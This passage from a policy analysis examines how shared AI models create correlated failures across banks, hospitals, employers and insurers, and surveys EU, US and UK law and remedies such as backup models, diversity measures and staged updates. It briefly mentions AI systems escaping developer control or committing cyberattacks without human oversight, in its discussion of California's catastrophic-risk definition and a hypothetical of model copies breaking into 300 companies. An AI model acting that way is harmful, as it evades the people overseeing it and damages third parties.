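Outside finance, EU law mostly puts the duties on the operator of an essential service. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that member states carry out through national legislation, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in eighteen sectors, including energy, transport, health and water. These organisations must have backups and continuity plans and must manage the security risks from their direct suppliers. For a hospital that uses an AI triage tool, the direct supplier is the tool's vendor, and the model provider is the vendor's supplier.

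NIS2 handles outages better than the AI Act's Code of Practice does. A hospital has to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, and a severe disruption counts even if it is reversible. If forty hospitals lost their triage software for a day because of one model, the authorities could receive forty warnings by the next day, but they would still have to work out that the incidents had the same cause.

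NIS2 also regulates cloud companies and data centres directly. It has no category for model developers, though a hosted model is arguably a kind of cloud service. The directive lets EU governments jointly assess the risks of a critical technology supply chain, but they don't appear to have done so for foundation models.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical and other non-cyber threats to essential services, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Governments had until July 2026 to identify their critical operators in eleven sectors, based partly on how many people depend on each operator, what alternatives those people have and which other sectors a disruption would affect. These operators must consider alternative supply chains. The criteria would suit a shared AI model well, but governments apply them to operators such as power companies, not to a model that several operators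 share.

| Deployer | Must it plan for a supplier's failure? | Does anyone supervise the shared supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, under DORA | Yes, if the authorities have designated it |
| Hospital or grid operator | Yes, if NIS2 or the resilience directive covers it | Cloud companies and data centres, but model developers only if they count as such |
| Retailer that screens job applicants | Generally no | Generally no |

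Like the retailer, most shops, recruitment agencies, law firms and landlords fall outside all three EU laws, and NIS2 leaves out most small organisations even in the sectors it covers. DORA doesn't cover every non-bank lender, so it might not apply to some of the forty lenders with the faulty credit model. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will apply to hiring and credit tools, but no law of the kind discussed here requires anyone to check how many employers share a model.

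### American laws with a single-incident threshold

Two American states regulate the developers of the most powerful models, much as the AI Act does. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and report serious safety incidents.

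Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also have one of a few listed causes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, but amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's.

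Suppose a faulty update makes triage software misjudge urgent cases, and two patients die or suffer serious injury at each of forty hospitals. The 80 victims are enough to meet the threshold if the update counts as one incident, but if each hospital's failure counts separately, each falls far short. The harm doesn't qualify under either count, because misjudging a patient isn't on the list of causes. An outage isn't on the list either, so it doesn't qualify however many people it harms.

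How incidents are counted does matter for harms on the list. Suppose copies of a model, acting without human oversight, break into 300 companies and cause $4 million of damage at each. The total of $1.2 billion passes the $1 billion threshold if the break-ins count as one incident, but not if they count as 300. A court might well treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would find that harder to do if the copies had misbehaved separately because of the same defect.

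A law has good reason to use a single-incident test, because a model with a billion users will be involved in many small mishaps, and without some limit a developer could pass the $1 billion mark through unrelated accidents. A test of common cause would suit this problem better, since it would add up failures from one defect and exclude unrelated ones. The single-incident test leaves it unclear whether failures from a shared defect count together.

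### One sector at a time

The best argument for supervising by sector is that the harm from a failure depends on what the model was doing. A bank supervisor knows that restoring payments is more urgent than restoring marketing systems, and it already has the registers, the staff and the power to inspect. The AI Office knows far more about the models but has no comparable record of who uses them or for what.

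Supervising each sector separately can miss a supplier that is modestly important in many sectors but critical in none. Suppose there are ten sectors, and each sector's supervisor steps in once ten of its organisations depend on a supplier for essential work. A supplier used only by twelve banks would be supervised, but one with eight such customers in each sector, 80 in total, would not. If the second supplier's model fails, the damage may also exceed the sum of the sectors' separate estimates, because a hospital copes less well with losing its triage software on a day when the power company and the ambulance service have also lost software they rely on.

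A supervisor's powers, like its information, are limited to its own sector. A bank supervisor can make a bank prepare for a power cut, but it can't tell the grid operator to choose another model. If several supervisors approach the model provider, they may make incompatible demands, or the provider may first serve the sector that faces the largest fines.

A general AI authority would still need the sectors to say which uses are essential, so none of this is a reason to take the task away from them. It does mean that somebody has to combine their findings. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive already requires governments to consider how sectors depend on each other, which gives EU countries a legal starting point. Sector supervision will remain weak against shared errors, though, because a complete list of suppliers doesn't show which people two models both misjudge.

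### Proposals to bring in AI providers

Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, think existing financial tools will probably be enough with some adjustment. They recommend reconsidering how much capital and ready cash banks must hold, using automatic trading halts more widely, and preparing central banks to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. They also recommend labelling financial products that rely on AI and requiring firms to understand the AI they use.

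These proposals address the danger of many funds selling at once better than the danger of a supplier failing. A trading halt gives people time to find out why the models are all selling. Extra capital can absorb a bank's losses from an outage, but it can't screen payments while the outage lasts. Cecchetti and colleagues seem aware of these limits, since they add that concentration among providers and uniform models "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

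Two of their other ideas would affect the supplier more directly. They argue that providers should have "skin in the game", meaning they should bear some of the losses, which would first require clearer rules on legal responsibility. They also argue that because there are only a few important providers, EU countries should pool their supervision of AI, perhaps testing models before financial firms may use them. They do not go as far as proposing that financial authorities oversee the providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

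DORA already lets EU authorities supervise cloud companies that aren't financial institutions, including foreign ones. EU financial firms may not use a designated foreign supplier unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated. The authorities could therefore designate a model developer without any new law, once financial firms' supplier registers show that enough banks depend on it.

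In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the British government to designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on as critical third parties. *Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News) connects the July designations with the committee's report, but the designations addressed only the cloud part of the recommendation. The case for designating AI providers has since grown stronger. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 53% of the AI systems that matter most to financial firms use AI from outside suppliers. The figure doesn't show how many of those systems run on the same model.

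The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could go further, because it covers essential services outside finance and lets regulators designate their critical suppliers. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI. Smith (2026) argues in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the developer of a model used by an energy company could become a critical supplier, wherever it is based, and that ministers could have the model inspected and tested. As first introduced, the bill required a critical supplier to serve the operator directly, which would have excluded a developer whose model reaches the energy company through a software vendor. The House of Commons was still considering changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

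Smith objects that Parliament has had little time to examine such broad powers. She also cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. If stricter rules meant to make dependence safer keep some developers away, deployers will have fewer models to choose from, and more of them will share the same one.

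Another addition to the bill could cause a correlated failure. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers want the power to order companies in energy, water, transport, health and other sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds, without publicly naming the supplier. If the supplier provided a widely used model, the order would take the model away from all those companies at once, as President Trump's order did to American agencies, and other customers might not learn that they should prepare.

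Shared dependence is also easy to miss in the wider British debate. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system. The ten gaps do not include the reliance of many organisations on the same model.

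## What reduces correlated failure

A deployer can add a second model without waiting for a law to require it. Redundancy is a long-established protection against breakdowns. A deployer can keep a spare system to take over when the first one stops, or run several systems on the same task and take the majority answer. Both methods depend on the systems failing at different times, and software engineers learned forty years ago that developing systems separately doesn't guarantee this.

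### Separate programs, the same mistakes

In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many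 as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Copying doesn't explain this, because the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others. They concluded only that voting helps less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

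In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

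Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence in favour of voting. However, one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173 without any voting. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

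The other replication covers more ground. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, and measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

share of the gain achieved = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

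A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model for unconventional solutions hardly helped. No combination did better than the best single model, so a deployer that can afford five models may be better off finding the best one.

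The exact percentages may not carry over to current models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models and the easiest and hardest problems. Their calculation also treats all test inputs of a problem as equally hard, so it overstates the gain under independence that unrelated models could achieve.

### A backup and a check

Neither replication tested outages, where a second supplier is much more useful. In the earlier example of two hospitals, two models were each down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, but they were down together for less than an hour because their outages were independent. If a tenth of each model's downtime instead comes from infrastructure they share, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year, which is still almost nine-tenths less downtime than with one model.

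A backup model requires a second contract and work to keep instructions and tests up to date for both models. But a deployer benefits directly from staying open, so it has a good reason to maintain one.

A second model is less useful as a check when its errors are correlated with the first one's. Suppose two models each get 10% of loan decisions wrong, and a person reviews every case on which they disagree. If the errors were independent, the second model would expose 90% of the first one's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.4, close to what researchers have measured between different language models, it exposes only 54%, and staff still have to review 11% of all cases.

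Agreement between the models can also mislead the people in charge. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that when similar models all fail, their agreement looks like confirmation. The institute suggests treating unanimous answers to unusual questions as a warning sign.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a simple test for any pair of systems in which one checks the other:

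ratio = share of the first system's own mistakes that the checker misses / share of mistakes from elsewhere that it misses

If a checking model misses 20% of the mistakes that testers planted but 50% of those the first model made, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 2.5, and the checker helps much less than its results on planted mistakes suggest. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of mistake and repeating the test whenever either model changes, but reports no measurements.

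Buying the checker from another company doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because both companies may have trained on the same public text. A check that works differently is safer. For example, a hospital could require a nurse to see every patient with chest pain, whatever the model's rating. This rule has none of the model's blind spots, but it covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. A human reviewer can also be independent, though probably less so after seeing the model's answer, so Ghanem suggests that reviewers write down their own judgement first.

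A firm can also instruct one of its AI agents to disagree. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe an investment system, built by a company they co-founded, in which 21 agents propose portfolios. One agent has to propose a portfolio as unlike the others as possible. Eighteen agents ranked its proposal last, but it still received 2.7% of the final mix. Such an agent may stop a fund from overlooking an option, but rival funds that bought the same system could end up with much the same portfolio.

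### Measuring how different two models are

A deployer choosing a second model can't tell from the suppliers' names how different the models are. Comparing their mistakes requires a large set of questions with known answers, which often doesn't exist for the deployer's own work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) avoids the need for such a set by comparing the models' ordinary answers to open-ended questions.

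Their method relies on file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when it compresses them together:

distance = (size of both compressed together − smaller compressed size) / larger compressed size

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffle the characters of each answer and measure the distance again to find how much of it comes only from length and choice of characters, and they remove that part.

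They applied the measure to 38 models and compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models that differed more gave the same wrong answer less often, but the link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their answers. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Part of this reduction occurred because the groups chosen for their differences more often had no majority.

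The correlation is too weak to certify that two particular models will fail independently. But the method is cheap and needs no access to the models' weights, so a bank supervisor could use it to find suspiciously similar pairs among the models banks have named as backups, and then test those pairs properly. Tieman and Markou studied only questions with fixed answers and left tool-using AI agents for later research.

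### Training models that do not share errors

A software vendor could go further and train several versions of its screening tool that are unlikely to reject the same good applicant. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, from November 2026, examines when this is possible with a single set of training data, which depends on why a model misclassifies a person.

If the data contain nobody like her, as in the earlier example of the rare group, only more data will help. The employer would need about seven times as much data to reduce its chance of missing the group from 37% to one in a thousand.

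The mistake may instead depend on random choices during training, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Retraining with new random choices can then produce a version that judges her correctly. The paper proves a guarantee for training methods that are stable in a particular sense: if the random choices stay the same and the data are replaced by a fresh sample, the prediction for any given person rarely changes. Call the chance that it does change the instability. Then, for most samples of data,

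chance that all versions misjudge her ≤ (2 × chance that one does + √instability)^(number of versions)

If each model version has a 5% chance of misjudging a person and the instability is 1%, the chance that five versions all misjudge that person is at most 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. With five copies of one version, it would be 5%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of possible data samples.

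Stable training needs far more data than ordinary training. When only a few versions are needed, the paper therefore recommends the simpler approach of dividing the data and training each version on its own part, though each is then somewhat less accurate than one trained on all the data. So far the theory covers only yes-or-no decisions. The paper mostly leaves models that share a foundation model to later research, so it doesn't yet help two hundred retailers whose tools are built on the same one.

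### Drawing lots

Employers that share a tool can avoid all rejecting the same people by leaving part of the decision to chance. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that scarce goods should not always go to whoever scores highest, because scores are uncertain and a fixed ranking can exclude the same people everywhere.

Suppose ten employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each interviews 25. If they all interview the top 25, the other 75 get no interviews. Now suppose each employer interviews the top 20 and fills the last five places by lottery from the applicants ranked 21st to 45th. If the employers draw separately, each of those 25 applicants has a 20% chance of an interview with any one employer and an 89% chance of at least one interview. The applicants ranked 21st to 25th do worse under the lottery, getting two interviews on average instead of ten.

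Employers lose little by using the lottery if the tool can't reliably tell the 23rd applicant from the 40th. But the lottery doesn't help a good applicant whom the tool ranks 90th unless employers widen the draw, which means interviewing more weak candidates. Lotteries are also suitable only when there isn't enough for everyone. Triage software, for example, should not send urgent patients home at random. And a lottery doesn't help when the model is down.

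### Staged updates and practice without AI

Providers can limit the damage from bad updates by releasing each update to a few customers first. Suppose an update raises the share of patients that triage software misjudges from 2% to 3%, and each of forty hospitals sees 200 patients a day. If the provider starts with two hospitals, the software misjudges about 84 of their patients in the first week instead of 56. Chance typically moves that number by about seven, so the hospitals should notice the fault if they check how urgent the cases actually were. The software misjudges 28 extra patients during this test, compared with 560 if all forty hospitals had received the update at once.

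A staged release delays improvements, including urgent security repairs, and requires the provider to run two versions for a while. Providers still have a good reason to stage releases, since a fault at two hospitals damages their reputation far less than one at forty. Deployers can help by keeping a fixed version while they test the next one, as Ang and colleagues do within each review of their portfolio. Neither measure catches a defect that was in the model from the start.

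Staff who can still do the job without AI protect against more kinds of failure, because they can take over during an outage, after a model is withdrawn, or when an update turns out to be faulty. Ghanem recommends regular practice without AI, with planted errors to test whether people can still find them. Working without the model one day a month gives up about 3% of the labour it saves. But practice isn't enough if a hospital has let most of its triage nurses go, and keeping them on gives up much of the saving that made the model attractive.

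### Testing and learning across firms

Each deployer's backup plan can look sound even if many deployers name the same second model, whose provider couldn't serve them all at once. A stress test across firms would reveal this. An authority would tell all the firms that a particular model had just failed, ask what they would do after an hour, a day and a week, and add up the demand on each backup.

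In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had damaged the databases of their main systems. This exercise is a partial precedent for testing firms that share AI models. In a test for shared models, the same supplier would have to fail for every firm. Testers could also look for shared errors by sending every firm the same thousand cases with known answers and counting the cases that most firms get wrong. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper on dependence on AI, recommends professional exams without AI and stress tests for work that relies on AI. Few firms are likely to volunteer for such exercises, because they take staff time and a firm that does badly may worry about what its supervisor will do next.

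Pooled records of real incidents can reveal errors that no single deployer has enough cases to detect. Each record would have to include the model and version, which ordinary business records often leave out. Even insurers, which see claims from thousands of firms, have trouble counting AI losses. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in policies covering cyberattacks, company directors and general liability.

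Firms may also keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. American aviation has addressed a similar problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot has reported it. A similar scheme for AI would cost little to run, but someone would have to offer firms comparable protection.

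### Insurance

Insurance can pay for failures and give customers a reason to avoid them, although it doesn't prevent failures itself. Correlated losses are unusually expensive to insure. In the earlier example of a hundred online shops, expected claims were €1,000 a year in total, but the reserve the insurer needed depended on whether the shops could fail together. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year on that reserve.

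| | Reserve | Expected claims plus cost of the reserve | Per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops fail independently | €4,000 | €1,320 a year | about €13 |
| Ten models with ten shops each | €12,000 | €1,960 a year | about €20 |
| One model for all shops | €100,000 | €9,000 a year | €90 |

Hardly any owner would pay €90 to insure an expected loss of €10. Insurers may therefore prefer to exclude the risk, and many are doing so. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could afford a loss of some $400 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one provider's mistake.

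Interest in exclusions has grown since. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers in July as preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most business customers hadn't checked their cover. Insurers fear simultaneous claims, but they are probably also excluding AI risks because they have little past data from which to set prices.

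Many older policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this silence could lead to disputes and that the market is split, with no clear standard. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects that the new exclusions could cause disputes too. John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

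A blanket exclusion also means insurers can't use premiums to encourage shops to choose different models. In the table, spreading the shops over ten models that fail independently cuts the cost from €90 per shop to about €20. An insurer that knew which model each shop used could offer a discount for choosing an uncommon one, giving the owner a financial reason to do so. This works only if the ten models fail independently, so the insurer would need the kind of measurements described above.

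### Who pays for being different

Without such a discount, a deployer that chooses an unusual model pays the extra cost while others get most of the benefit. Suppose forty hospitals use one triage model, which has a 0.5% chance each year of failing everywhere. One hospital could switch to a different model that fails just as often but costs €50,000 a year more. If keeping its emergency department running normally during such a failure would avoid €20 million of harm in the region, the switch is worth €100,000 a year on average. If that benefit is spread evenly over the patients of all forty hospitals, the hospital's own patients get only €2,500 of it.

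*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) works out the same conflict for farmers who choose between two models. Each farmer prefers the more accurate one. But shared errors can add up, for example if many fields release too much fertiliser into the same river. With very many farmers, moving some of them to the less accurate model reduces the total harm if

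weight on shared errors > extra error of the second model / (2 × correlation × error of the first model)

where the correlation is between the errors of farmers who use the same model. If the second model's error is 10% larger and the correlation is 0.5, the weight has to be more than 0.1. At a weight of 1, the best arrangement has 43% of farmers using the worse model. This assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If they overlap enough, spreading farmers over both is never worthwhile.

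Competition sometimes gives firms a reason to differ. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), two providers compete for customers who want correct predictions. A theorem in the paper implies that the providers choose different models if the less accurate model alone is correct at least half as often as the more accurate model alone is. Each provider can then win customers who would get wrong predictions from the other. This might work for lenders, which profit from good borrowers that others turn down, but hospitals and grid operators don't compete for customers in this way.

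Firms may also benefit from using the same data or models. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that two sellers can both settle on data from the same vendor, and neither wants to switch. Having more models to choose from doesn't reliably prevent this. In an example from *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), two platforms use different models until a third becomes available. Both then adopt the third, and users end up slightly worse off.

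| Remedy | Helps mainly against | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup model | Outages and withdrawals | Deployer | Mostly the deployer |
| Less popular model | Failures of the popular one | Deployer | Mostly others |
| Lottery for some places | The same people losing everywhere | Employer | Applicants |
| Staged updates | Faulty updates | Provider | Provider and its customers |
| Practice without AI | Outages, withdrawals, faulty updates | Deployer | Deployer and its neighbours |
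| Joint tests and records | Hidden dependence, repeated errors | Authorities and participants | Everyone, including firms that stay out |

Backups and staged updates need the least outside help, because whoever pays for them also benefits. An authority could require the other remedies, pay for them or tax the alternatives. *Cognitive Debt* proposes a tax on AI use that rises as the market concentrates on fewer models. But nobody knows how high the tax should be, and it would discourage deployers from using a model that may be popular because it is the best.

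For essential services, paying a few deployers not to rely on the common model looks more practical. Some countries already pay power stations to be available when electricity is short, even if they rarely run. A health ministry could pay three of the forty hospitals to use another triage model, or to keep enough nurses to work without one. The first few hospitals would add the most protection, so the ministry wouldn't need to pay all forty. It would have to know which model each hospital uses.
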